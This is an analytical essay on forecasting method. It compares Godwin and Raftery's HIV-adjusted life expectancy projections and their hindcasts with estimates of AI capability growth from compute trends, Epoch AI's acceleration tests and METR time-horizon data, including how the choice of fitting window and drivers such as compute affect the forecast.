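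### Forecasting the cause

To forecast with this equation, Godwin and Raftery also had to project untreated HIV. For prevalence, they took a single projection to 2100 from UNAIDS, the UN's HIV programme, as the middle path for each country. They then generated 1,000 paths with an epidemic model called EPP, divided each path by the EPP median, and multiplied the UNAIDS projection by the resulting ratios. If one EPP path was 20% above the median in 2040, for example, the corresponding forecast path was 20% above the UNAIDS figure that year. They handled Liberia separately because its projected prevalence was so close to zero that the ratios became absurdly large.

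UNAIDS recommends EPP only for projections of about five years. To run it to 2100, the forecasters had to assume how the epidemic would fade. *Probabilistic Population Projections for Countries with Generalized HIV/AIDS Epidemics* (Sharrow, Godwin and colleagues, 2016) reports that they assumed the parameter for recruitment into the high-risk group halves every 20 years and the force of infection halves every 30. By 2100, the force of infection therefore falls to about 14% of its 2015 value. All 1,000 paths share this assumed decline, so their spread doesn't include the possibility that it is wrong.

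Godwin and Raftery used one fixed UNAIDS path of treatment coverage for each country, so their intervals include no uncertainty about coverage. They name the quality of the treatment data and projections as a limitation. In the worked example, coverage of 50% instead of 70% in period 2 would cut the gain from treatment from 8.0 years to 4.8, while prevalence a tenth higher in every period would raise it only to 8.8. During a recovery, the forecast can therefore be much more sensitive to coverage, which they held fixed, than to prevalence, which they simulated 1,000 times. Holding coverage fixed makes their intervals too narrow, though they may have had little choice, since coverage estimates began only in 2000–2005.

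They did widen the intervals in another way, by giving epidemic countries larger random shocks throughout the projection. Even with the HIV term, life expectancy was more erratic in these countries than elsewhere, so they based the shocks on the typical size of the errors at each level of life expectancy, measured separately for the two groups. This extra noise may partly make up for the missing uncertainty about treatment, though its size was not based on that uncertainty.

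### The hindcasts

Godwin and Raftery tested the model by fitting it to data up to 2005 and forecasting the next two five-year periods. They also fitted it to data up to 2010 and forecast the next five-year period. The table gives the published results for women in epidemic countries, which match those in the preprint. "Without HIV" means the hierarchical model with no covariate.

| Fitted to | Forecast period | Forecasts | Mean error without HIV | Mean error with HIV | 95% coverage without HIV | 95% coverage with HIV |
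|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–2005 | 2005–2010 | 40 | 2.40 years | 2.22 | 63% | 83% |
| 1950–2005 | 2010–2015 | 29 | 4.95 | 2.39 | 52% | 93% |
| 1950–2005 | Both | 69 | 3.47 | 2.29 | 58% | 87% |
| 1950–2010 | 2010–2015 | 29 | 2.24 | 1.74 | 62% | 97% |

With the HIV term, the mean error fell by a third across both periods, and 20 more of the 69 outcomes were within the 95% intervals. Godwin and Raftery report similar results for men in the preprint, with mean error falling from 3.74 years to 2.49 and coverage rising from 51% to 84%.

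The number of forecasts drops from 40 to 29 because the UN had no new data for 11 of the epidemic countries. Its published 2010–2015 figures for those countries were its own earlier projections, and Godwin and Raftery sensibly refused to score forecasts against other forecasts. As a result, more than a quarter of the epidemic countries are missing from the period when treatment mattered most.

### Did the forecasts use hindsight?

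About nine-tenths of the total reduction in error came from the 29 forecasts made ten years ahead. These are also the forecasts in which hindsight could have helped.

In Godwin and Raftery's equation, the gain in life expectancy depends on the change in untreated HIV one period earlier. A forecast for 2005–2010 therefore needs only HIV and treatment figures up to 2005, which belong to the fitting period. A forecast for 2010–2015 made from the same starting point also needs the change in untreated HIV between 2000–2005 and 2005–2010. Treatment spread during those years, and nobody in 2005 knew how fast that would happen.

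Godwin and Raftery do not say whether they used the recorded figures for those years or a forecast that someone could have made in 2005. It seems more likely that they used the recorded figures, because the only set of UNAIDS series they describe ran well past 2005. If so, the fall from 4.95 to 2.39 years shows that the model translates a known change in treatment into the right change in life expectancy. This is useful, but it doesn't show how accurate the projection would have been if the forecaster had also had to predict the treatment programme.

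In the other two tests, the equation requires no covariate values from after the fitting period, and the HIV term cut the mean error by 8% in one and 22% in the other. The timing is still somewhat uncertain, because Sharrow and colleagues write the same equation in a way that leaves the lag unclear. If the change in untreated HIV comes from the same period as the gain, all the tests may have relied on hindsight.

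A stricter test by He apparently used only HIV data from before 2005 to forecast life expectancy for 2005–2010 in 38 countries. The mean error was 2.09 years with HIV and 1.92 without it, so the covariate did not improve the central forecast. But including it raised the coverage of the 95% intervals from 58% to 84%. The result is weak evidence against Godwin and Raftery's version, because He used the level of untreated HIV and gave every country the same curve. But it suggests that a covariate can look much better when its later values are known.

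### What the better coverage owes to wider intervals

The gain in coverage is harder to interpret than the fall in error because Godwin and Raftery's HIV model adds both the covariate and larger shocks for epidemic countries. Larger shocks widen the intervals, and wider intervals contain more outcomes whether or not the covariate explains anything. A model with the larger shocks but no covariate would have separated the two effects, but they do not report one.

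They also measured the size of the larger shocks from errors up to 2010–2015, the last period of the test. Unless they measured it again for each hindcast, the width of the intervals depended partly on the outcomes used to test them. This doesn't affect the fall in mean error, which depends on the middle of the forecast and not its width.

The table compares the full model only with the same model without HIV, so these hindcasts do not show how much the full model would improve on Lee-Carter. Many of these countries lack the death rates by age that a Lee-Carter forecast requires.

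### Recovery and onset

By 2005 the fitting data already included the epidemic's damage in dozens of countries, so the hindcasts test whether the model can forecast a recovery. Treatment had hardly begun, so the estimate of β must have come mostly from countries where untreated HIV was rising and life expectancy was falling. The most impressive part of the result is that the same estimate also worked when untreated HIV fell and life expectancy rose. Godwin and Raftery had good reason to expect this, because clinical studies had found that people on treatment live nearly as long as people without HIV.

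Forecasting the onset would have been a different task, because in 1985 a demographer had no earlier epidemic of this kind from which to estimate β. Under the model's starting assumption alone, a rise in untreated HIV from zero to 20% would have had an expected effect of zero, with a standard deviation of about 17 years. The demographer would also have had to foresee the rise. The model could therefore have produced intervals wide enough to reflect the danger, but only if someone had thought to include HIV.

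For any cause that has not yet varied much, AI forecasters are closer to the position of mortality forecasters in 1985. They can add the cause to the equation, but they would have to choose its coefficient by judgement or from evidence outside the series, such as the clinical studies of HIV treatment.

### South Africa and Botswana

South Africa had a prevalence of 17.5% in 2010–2015. It is one of the countries missing from the table for that period, but Godwin and Raftery checked it separately. The UN put women's life expectancy at 59.1 years and the national statistics office put it at 60.7. The model fitted to 2010 gave a 95% interval of 56.6 to 65.1, and the model fitted to 2005 gave 51.6 to 63.7, so both intervals contain both figures. (The preprint prints the lower end of the second interval as 61.3, which would exclude them. Since the accompanying text describes a success, this is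 almost certainly a misprint.)

Adding HIV to the model raises South Africa's forecast for the rest of the century. The model without HIV projects women's life expectancy in 2100 to be only slightly above its pre-epidemic level, because its estimate of the country's normal trend includes the decades of progress lost to the epidemic. The model with HIV projects that life expectancy will return to that level and then rise steadily.

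In Botswana, the covariate has the opposite effect. The model with HIV forecasts a slightly slower rise than the model without it, with a narrower interval. Treatment spread early there, and much of the recovery was already in the data. The model without HIV probably extrapolates this rebound as if it were the underlying pace. Leaving out a cause can therefore make a forecast too low or too high, depending on whether most of the recovery is still to come or has already happened.

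Botswana could also account for most of the advantage that Godwin and Raftery's model had over Spectrum, the much more detailed model that the UN was using for epidemic countries. For 2010–2015, their model had a mean error of 2.17 years, compared with 2.70 for the UN's projection. Over 29 countries, that is a total difference of about 15 years. Botswana's life expectancy rose by nearly 20 years from the UN's earlier estimate for 2005–2010, and the simpler model largely captured that jump.

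Some of that jump is probably a correction to the data. One estimate comes from the UN's 2012 revision and the other from its 2015 revision, and the World Bank series for both sexes rose by only 15 years from 2001 to 2019. In the model, moving from no treatment to full treatment at Botswana's prevalence of 24.3% would add 15.6 years.

### From life expectancy to population

A population forecast needs death rates at each age, and HIV mainly kills adults in their thirties and forties. Sharrow and colleagues converted the life expectancy forecasts into death rates by age, using a weighted sum of three typical age patterns. The weights depend on life expectancy and HIV prevalence. They then combined the results with forecasts of births and migration.

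In a hindcast for 2010–2015 covering all 40 countries, the mean error in life expectancy was 2.5 years for women and 2.3 for men. The 95% intervals for women's life expectancy contained the outcome in 90% of countries. For total population, the 80% intervals contained 97% of outcomes, so they were too wide. These scores include the countries that Godwin and Raftery excluded. Sharrow and colleagues acknowledge that some of the UN figures they used as data are modelled.

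The HIV model's central forecast for 2050 has about 7% fewer people in Botswana than the UN's 2015 projection and 13.7% fewer in Zimbabwe, but 11.5% more in Sierra Leone, where the epidemic is small. The shortfalls grow because women who die young have fewer children, and so fewer grandchildren. Across all 40 countries, the difference in 2100 is 1.7%, or about 52.5 million people.

The weights for the age patterns use HIV prevalence but not treatment, because treatment coverage had not yet varied enough between countries for Sharrow and colleagues to estimate its effect. A country with high prevalence therefore gets the age pattern of a severe epidemic even if nearly everyone with HIV is on treatment. As a result, the forecasts for Botswana and Zimbabwe, where prevalence stays high for decades, may overstate deaths among young women.

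### How the UN handles HIV

In 2015 the UN used the hierarchical model for most countries but kept Spectrum for the 40 with generalised epidemics. Spectrum sorts adults into 15 groups by HIV status and tracks movement between them. According to Sharrow and colleagues, the UN took its central forecast from Spectrum, simulated a range with the hierarchical model, and shifted that range to centre it on the Spectrum forecast. So the central forecasts to 2100 for these countries came from a model that the UNAIDS expert group considers unreliable more than five years ahead.

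The UN has since built treatment into its estimates of past mortality. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) describes a Bayesian hierarchical model for the risk of dying between ages 15 and 60 that accounts for HIV prevalence, treatment coverage and child mortality. For 23 countries, analysts also choose the age pattern of deaths from a set calibrated to HIV prevalence and treatment coverage, which addresses the weakness in Sharrow and colleagues' method. South Africa is not among the 23 because its death registration is now good enough to use directly. For short crises such as wars and COVID-19, the UN estimates the extra deaths separately and adds them to the underlying rates.

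In the same document's 2022 figures, HIV prevalence among women aged 15 to 49 was 21.1% in Botswana and 5.8% in the Republic of the Congo, but treatment coverage was 97.9% in Botswana and 24.6% in the Congo. About 0.4% of women in this age group therefore had untreated HIV in Botswana, compared with 4.4% in the Congo. If Godwin and Raftery's coefficient still holds, full treatment would add about 2.8 years to women's life expectancy in the Congo but only 0.3 in Botswana. Almost all future gains in Botswana would then have to come from the underlying curve.

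## Test whether the AI growth rate has already changed

The AI baseline used a drift of 1.86 doublings a year, the growth rate of METR's whole time-horizon series from 2019 to 2025. That drift is a good basis for a forecast only if the series was still growing at that rate when it ended. Training compute is easier to check, and researchers have already revised its growth rate several times.

### Compute growth since 2012

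In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI reported in *AI and Compute* that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. Their record ran from AlexNet, an image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that used some 300,000 times as much compute. Compute grew at almost the same rate between those two systems alone, with about 18 doublings in 61 months.

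*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), by Jaime Sevilla, Lennart Heim and colleagues, used a longer record and found slower growth. It divided the history into dated eras. Training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. In late 2015, some companies began to train models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as the rest, and compute for these large-scale models doubled about every ten months. The paper treated AlphaGo Zero as an outlier.

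A jump in level can look like fast growth to someone who fits one line through it. If evenly spaced data jump once in the middle of the fitting window, a regression line becomes steeper by

extra slope = 1.5 × size of the jump / length of the window

A tenfold jump is 3.3 doublings, so in the middle of a five-year window it adds one doubling a year to the fitted rate. A hundredfold jump adds two. Subtracting one or two from Amodei and Hernandez's rate of 3.5 doublings a year leaves 1.5 to 2.5, close to the two a year that Sevilla and colleagues found for the period after 2010. This comparison is rough because the jump didn't come exactly in the middle of the window.

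By 2024 Epoch AI described the whole period since 2010 with a single growth rate of four- to fivefold a year. Its more recent figure for frontier language models is about fivefold a year since 2020, or a doubling every five months. A forecaster in 2018 who extended the 3.4-month doubling time for five years would have projected a 200,000-fold increase. At fivefold a year the increase is about 3,000-fold, so the forecast would have been about 66 times too high.

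These later estimates all fall within or near the four- to sixfold range that Sarma and colleagues give, so they show no recent acceleration in training compute, but this finding does not extend to capability.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests for a change in four measures of capability. The first two are the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. Epoch AI built the other two with the same kind of formula as the ECI. One combines several mathematics benchmarks, and the other is based on WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark in which models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools.

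The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, y is the measure, t is the number of years since the first observation, and the other letters are values to estimate.

| Curve | Formula | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | A constant rate |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A jump and a new rate |
| Piecewise line | a + bt, with at most one bend | A new rate at a date chosen from the data |
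| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Slow acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration of varying strength |
| Exponential | a + b × exp(ct) | Growth whose rate itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite capability at a finite date |

Reasoning models are systems that produce a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024.

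To compare the curves, the team fitted each one to the models released before a cutoff date and measured how well it predicted the later ones. They then repeated this, adding one observation each time. The first cutoff was January 2024 for METR's series, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Before running the test, they chose the error over the six months after each cutoff as their main score.

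Frequent releases can distort a test like this, because several small updates may outweigh a single large advance. The team prepared four versions of the data: only record-setting models, only the main numbered releases from three large companies, the best score available on each day, and a daily series with straight lines drawn between the records. They also dropped single observations, or a tenth of the daily series at a time, to see whether this changed which curve fit best.

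Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, whichever way the team prepared the data. Across those three, fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started from a higher level, and their trend was two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted it best. It was a weak test because it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. WeirdML may also differ because developers have not trained their models for such a restricted setting.

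This is good evidence that one constant rate doesn't describe the period since 2023, but it is less conclusive about what replaced it. Epoch AI found that several accelerating curves also predicted well on each individual measure. The three measures also provide less evidence than three independent series would, because they score many of the same models, mostly on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

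The reasoning split also benefits from hindsight. The earliest cutoffs for METR's series and the ECI came before o1-preview, so a forecaster could not have split the data then. The split could improve forecasts only after there were enough reasoning models to draw a second line. As with HIV in 1985, the model can describe a recovery or a boom in progress, but it could not have predicted the start.

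Five of the study's eight curves can only accelerate or, in the limiting case, stay straight. None of the eight levels off, so the study can't show whether growth is approaching a plateau.

### Three growth rates from one series

In January 2026 METR published new time horizons based on its larger task suite, and calculated the doubling time from three starting dates. The last column of the table projects the 320-minute horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 to the end of 2026. Anthropic released that model on 24 November 2025, so the projection covers 402 days. At 131 days per doubling, for example, the horizon doubles 3.07 times, reaching 8.4 times its original length.

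| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 22 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 45 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 124 hours |

All three windows end with the same model, so their growth rates differ because they start at different times. The horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024, which is half a doubling in 14 months. Over the next 18 months it grew 64-fold, or six doublings. A window that opens in 2024 starts near the end of the flat stretch, which is the start date a forecaster would choose to get the highest growth rate.

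Random shocks might explain the faster growth, depending on how large they usually are. At the long-run rate of 1.86 doublings a year, the 560 days from GPT-4o to Opus 4.5 would have brought 2.9 doublings, but there were six. If yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.7 doublings, as in the baseline, the standard deviation over 560 days is 0.87 doublings and the excess is 3.6 standard deviations. If the yearly figure is 1.4, the higher of the two values that Farmer and Lafond's curves imply, the excess is only 1.8 standard deviations. Starting from GPT-4o also overstates the evidence for a change, because that starting point is chosen with the knowledge that growth sped up afterwards. However, the long-run rate includes the fast months, so the earlier rate was below 1.86 and the excess over it was larger than calculated here. On balance, a change in rate is likely, but a forecaster who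 expects large random shocks could still doubt it.

Part of the increase may be a one-time jump. If reasoning models brought a gain of one doubling near the middle of the two years from January 2024, that would add 0.75 doublings a year to the slope of the fitted line. Without the jump, the doubling time since 2024 would be about 108 days instead of 89, and the forecast for the end of 2026 would fall from 124 hours to about 70.

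Earlier estimates fit this explanation. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. METR's old tasks gave 109 days for all models since the start of 2024, which is shorter than Greenblatt's figure for either year. Models released after August 2025 account for some of the difference. A jump between the two years would also shorten the combined doubling time, because it steepens a line fitted through both years without changing the slope within either year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January figures, interprets them as tenfold growth a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027.

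### What happened in 2026

The next measurement came within weeks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The three doubling times would have put it at 7, 8 and just under 10 hours. The result exceeded all three, and Cotra concluded from it that a January forecast for the year was much too low. But the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the result was compatible with any of the three rates.

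The interval was so wide because the model was close to the limit of what the test could measure. Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. If a model fails only a few tasks, its estimated horizon depends heavily on which ones it fails.

METR addressed this question on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. This is evidence against a slowdown on tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America gives no new doubling time, so we can't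 tell from its report whether 22, 45 or 124 hours was the best forecast.

Progress on work that requires judgment is harder to express as a rate. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. But the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These ratings show improvement, but they can't be used to calculate a doubling time. Newsroom America reports that METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

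Data from inside AI companies point to much shorter horizons. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons projected from ECI scores with those that OpenAI and Google measured on their own work. At 80% success, the projections are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at 131 days per doubling, company work is 22 months behind the benchmark. If the gap were constant, both would still grow at the same rate. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections did. If that continues, the benchmark trend overstates both the length of horizons on real work and how fast they grow, but four months of data from one company are weak evidence for a trend.

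### The dispute over the shape of the curve

Forecasters who accept that growth sped up must still decide whether it is now steady, still accelerating or about to slow. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, tried to answer this with a Bayesian model of METR's results. The model jointly estimates each AI system's ability, each task's difficulty and a curve for how ability rises over time. Moss tried a straight line, which corresponds to a steady doubling time, as well as two curves that can accelerate and one that levels off.

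All four curves fitted about equally well, but their forecasts differed. The table shows when each curve reaches a 50% time horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95% intervals in brackets. Some forecasters associate the 125-year horizon with fully automated coding.

| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
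| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

The straight-line and quadratic forecasts differ by ten months for the one-month threshold and by two and a half years for the 125-year threshold. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, but the data did not move the estimate of that date from where Moss's starting assumptions had put it.

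This seems to conflict with Epoch AI's finding, but the two analyses tested the curves differently. Moss left out individual results and predicted them from the rest. A system's ability can mostly be estimated from its results on other tasks, so the choice of curve probably makes little difference to that score. Epoch AI left out everything after a cutoff date, which is closer to forecasting, so the curve's shape matters more. Moss's main analysis also used only METR's newer data. When Moss added the older models, a bend appeared that no single smooth curve fitted well. Both analyses therefore suggest that the rate changed around 2024, but neither can identify the curve that growth has followed since.

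Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, made the case for a plateau in February. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models:

horizon = γ × σ(δ₁ × release date + δ₂)

The constant γ is the height of the plateau. Growth in minutes is fastest at the inflection point, estimated to be 6 June 2025, and slows after that. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve.

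That comparison favours the S-curve because Ge and colleagues minimised errors in minutes, whereas METR fitted its line to logarithms. This difference has little to do with whether horizons are reaching a plateau. When errors are measured in minutes, missing a 5-minute horizon by half adds about 6 to the squared error, while missing a 170-minute horizon by half adds more than 7,000. The latest few models therefore largely determine the S-curve, while METR's line gives the same proportional error equal weight for every model. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two errors are not directly comparable and that they tested the curve only on the data they used to fit it.

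Later models allow a better test. This kind of S-curve reaches half its final height at its inflection point. On METR's old tasks, the record-setting models on either side of the June 2025 inflection point had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, so the plateau was probably a little over 200 minutes. Opus 4.5 scored 289 minutes on those tasks, although its interval was wide enough to include 200. Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours on the new tasks. Switching to the new tasks had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and the same adjustment would raise the plateau to a little over five hours, at the very bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6. The predicted plateau is therefore almost certainly wrong, and the continued gains in METR's November update make it even less plausible.

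Ge and colleagues' more general argument still holds. They treat capability as a product of technologies, each of which follows its own S-curve, so their growth rates add on a logarithmic scale. If three technologies grow at the same rate and then mature one after another, total growth falls to two-thirds of its starting rate, then one-third, then zero. Growth can speed up again only if a new technology joins. Their fitted model treats reasoning as such a technology, with an inflection point on 6 June 2026. The November results show no clear slowdown since then, but growth measured in minutes can keep rising for a while after an inflection point if the underlying models also improve.

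Nguyen and Fithian's October 2026 critique does not dispute the exponential trend. They point out that the horizons are estimated without using release dates, so the method does not build in the trend. The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes probably did not create the speed-up in growth, even though models passed through it at about the same time, because it barely affects METR's published horizons. If the longer tasks that METR added in November have flat or steep stretches of their own, growth rates from the new suite may not be comparable with those from the old one.

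Time horizons may also overstate gains in ability once they get long. Cotra notes that people can usually divide a month-long project into smaller pieces, but can't easily split an hour of debugging. If that holds for most long projects, a system that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any length. Its horizon would then rise sharply after only a small improvement in ability. Cotra thinks splitting projects this way probably won't fully work, because dividing up a large project well is itself a long task.

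Lewis (2026), in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, objects more broadly that a benchmark can show that one model is better than another but not by how much, which we need to know to claim acceleration. The objection applies to claims about capability in general, because rescaling the vertical axis can turn any accelerating curve into a straight line. It matters less for forecasts of the time horizon itself, because a forecast of how many hours METR will report next year has a fixed scale and can be checked.

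### Task choice and uncertain human times

METR's January update also shows how much the growth rate depends on the tasks. On the old suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. On the new suite, it was 131 days, mainly because the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. At 165 days, Opus 4.5's horizon would reach 29 hours by the end of 2026 instead of 45. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so each rate may be right for its own suite. METR also changed the software that runs the tests, but that had little effect.

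The data are weakest for long tasks. The new suite has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR has timed people on only five of them, and the other times are estimates. Across the whole suite, experts estimated the time for 29% of tasks, according to Nguyen and Fithian. Such estimates can be inaccurate. In a discussion of Moss's analysis, a statistician who works with METR recalled hearing that, for some tasks with both an estimated and a measured time, only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time.

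ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how this uncertainty affects the results. Allowing for failed human attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which is mostly reassuring for a growth forecast because it depends on the slope of the trend.

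The measured growth rate would be too low if METR gave the hardest tasks to its fastest people. The recorded times for long tasks would then be too short, and so would the horizons of the newest models. For example, doubling Opus 4.5's horizon while leaving GPT-4's unchanged would raise the growth between them from 6.5 doublings to 7.5, or by about 15%. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias without more data from METR.

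The level matters more for forecasts at 80% success. Moss argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty and the hard ones lower the average success rate. In the discussion, METR's side replied that its curves already reflect much of that variation, and Moss withdrew part of the criticism. The statistician's model gave 80% horizons twice as long as METR's. These disagreements change forecast dates. In Moss's straight-line model, allowing for the hard tasks moves the date for a one-month horizon at 80% success from February 2029 to October 2030.

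### Choosing a fitting window

The starting date affects the 2026 forecast more than the task suite or the human times do, so a forecaster needs to state which date they chose. The following procedure uses the time horizon as an example.

1. Settle on one quantity, one scale and one version of the measurement. Join two versions only if enough models have results on both to show how they differ.
2. List the possible starting dates, with a reason for each that doesn't come from the shape of the series. The release of the first reasoning model in September 2024 is a reason. January 2024 is only the start of a calendar year.
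3. Fit each window with and without a one-time jump. If the growth rate falls sharply when the jump is included, most of the apparent acceleration may be a change in level.
4. Run hindcasts for each window, using only data available at the time, and compare the errors six months ahead. A small difference should not decide the matter, since the period from January 2024 to April 2026 contains only four separate six-month intervals.
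5. Combine the long-run and recent rates unless the hindcasts clearly favour one, and publish the forecast from every window beside the combined one.

The hierarchical model's weighting can also combine AI growth rates, with the long-run rate of 1.86 doublings a year replacing the world average and the rate of 3.9 since GPT-4o replacing the country's record. With yearly shocks of 0.7 doublings, the recent rate has a standard error of 0.57. Suppose growth rates differ between eras with a standard deviation of one doubling a year. The weight on the recent rate is then 1² / (1² + 0.57²) = 0.76, and the combined rate is 3.4 doublings a year, or one every 107 days. If the shocks are twice as large, the weight falls to 0.44 and the doubling time rises to 132 days.

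The method is less reliable for AI than for mortality. Raftery and colleagues had data from more than a hundred countries, so they could estimate how much countries differ. AI has had perhaps two or three eras of growth, so the standard deviation of one doubling is a guess. A forecaster who thinks rates rarely change should choose a smaller value, which keeps the estimate closer to the long-run rate. The combined rate is also approximate because the two rates in this example share some data.

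Whichever rate forecasters prefer, they should show readers how each choice affects the forecast. The next table does this for Opus 4.5's horizon at the end of 2026. The central forecast of 45 hours uses METR's doubling time since 2023, and each row changes one assumption.

| What changes | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Start of the fitting window: 2019, 2023 or 2024 | 22 to 124 hours |
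| Opus 4.5's horizon, across METR's interval of 170 to 729 minutes | 24 to 102 hours |
| Doubling time since 2023, across METR's interval of 107 to 161 days | 30 to 72 hours |
| Doubling time 10% shorter or longer, to allow for uncertain human times | 37 to 57 hours |
| Doubling time since 2023 from the old or the new task suite | 29 to 45 hours |

Only the second and third ranges come from METR's statistical intervals, and none of the ranges allows for a new change in the growth rate during 2026. Such a change is the largest source of uncertainty, so the range of 30 to 72 hours understates the full uncertainty.

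## Estimate what drives AI capability growth

METR's time horizon probably began to grow faster around 2024, and a trend line alone can't be used to predict the next change. Godwin and Raftery could forecast a recovery in life expectancy because they had estimated how strongly it responds to untreated HIV. To forecast changes in AI capability growth the same way, a forecaster needs to measure a cause of that growth and estimate its effect. Compute is the natural candidate because developers spend heavily on it and researchers can roughly measure it. The table matches the parts of the HIV model with AI counterparts.

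| Part of the model | HIV version | AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Five-year gain in life expectancy | Yearly change in the logarithm of the time horizon, or in the ECI |
| Units | Countries, 40 of them with epidemics | AI companies, countries or families of models |
| Growth without the cause | A curve learned from many countries | A constant yearly gain |
| Covariate | Change in the share of people with untreated HIV | Change in the logarithm of compute |
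| Coefficient | −0.64 years for each percentage point | Doublings of the time horizon for each doubling of compute |

The AI coefficient is an elasticity, the percentage change in the time horizon that goes with a 1% change in compute. If it is 0.5, quadrupling compute doubles the time horizon.

### Why steady growth hides its cause

The simplest AI version of Godwin and Raftery's equation is

yearly change in log horizon = b + γ × yearly change in log compute + random shock

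Here γ is the elasticity and b is the growth that would continue if compute stayed constant. If compute doubles exactly twice every year, the horizon grows by an average of b + 2γ doublings a year. In METR's long-run series, that average is 1.86, which many pairs of b and γ would produce.

| γ | b | Growth so far | Growth if compute doubles only once a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 0 | 1.86 | 0.93 |
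| 0.45 | 0.96 | 1.86 | 1.41 |
| 0 | 1.86 | 1.86 | 1.86 |

All three rows fit the past equally well. More years of steady compute growth wouldn't help a forecaster choose between them, because all three would give the same sum each year. But if compute growth halved, the forecasts in the top and bottom rows would differ 25-fold after five years.

Real compute growth varies a little, and the precision of γ depends on how much:

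standard error of γ = σ / √(sum of squared departures of compute growth from its average)

If yearly shocks are 0.7 doublings, as in the baseline, and compute grows by 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2, 1.8 and 2.0 doublings in six successive years, the standard error is 2.2 and the 95% interval is ±4.3, which is far too wide to be useful. If compute had grown by 0, 4, 1, 3, 0 and 4 doublings instead, the average would be the same but the interval would shrink to ±0.3.

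Untreated HIV varied in this second way. It rose to a fifth or more of the population in some countries and hardly at all in others, and later fell as treatment spread, faster in Botswana than in the Republic of the Congo. Countries without epidemics showed how life expectancy grows when the covariate stays at zero. Because of this variation, the data cut the standard deviation of the HIV coefficient from 0.83 to 0.17. *Modeling Age-Specific Mortality for Countries with Generalized HIV Epidemics* similarly required populations with different levels of HIV, and with both new and old epidemics, to relate death rates to HIV. No frontier AI developer has kept its compute flat, so AI has no equivalent of the countries without HIV.

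Regressing capability on compute alone will probably overstate the effect of compute, because later models have both more compute and better algorithms. Ho and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing models of different sizes within a family, which share the same algorithms and data. Converted to the ECI's scale, their average slope is roughly 4 to 5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, regressed the ECI on compute across models in general and got 6.5 points. The two figures come from different data, but the second is higher, as we would expect if algorithms improved as compute grew.

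### A model that ties the time horizon to compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used economic theory to supply what the record lacks. They assume that the time horizon Y depends on effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute and A is the multiplier from better algorithms. If growth means the yearly change in a logarithm, then

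growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

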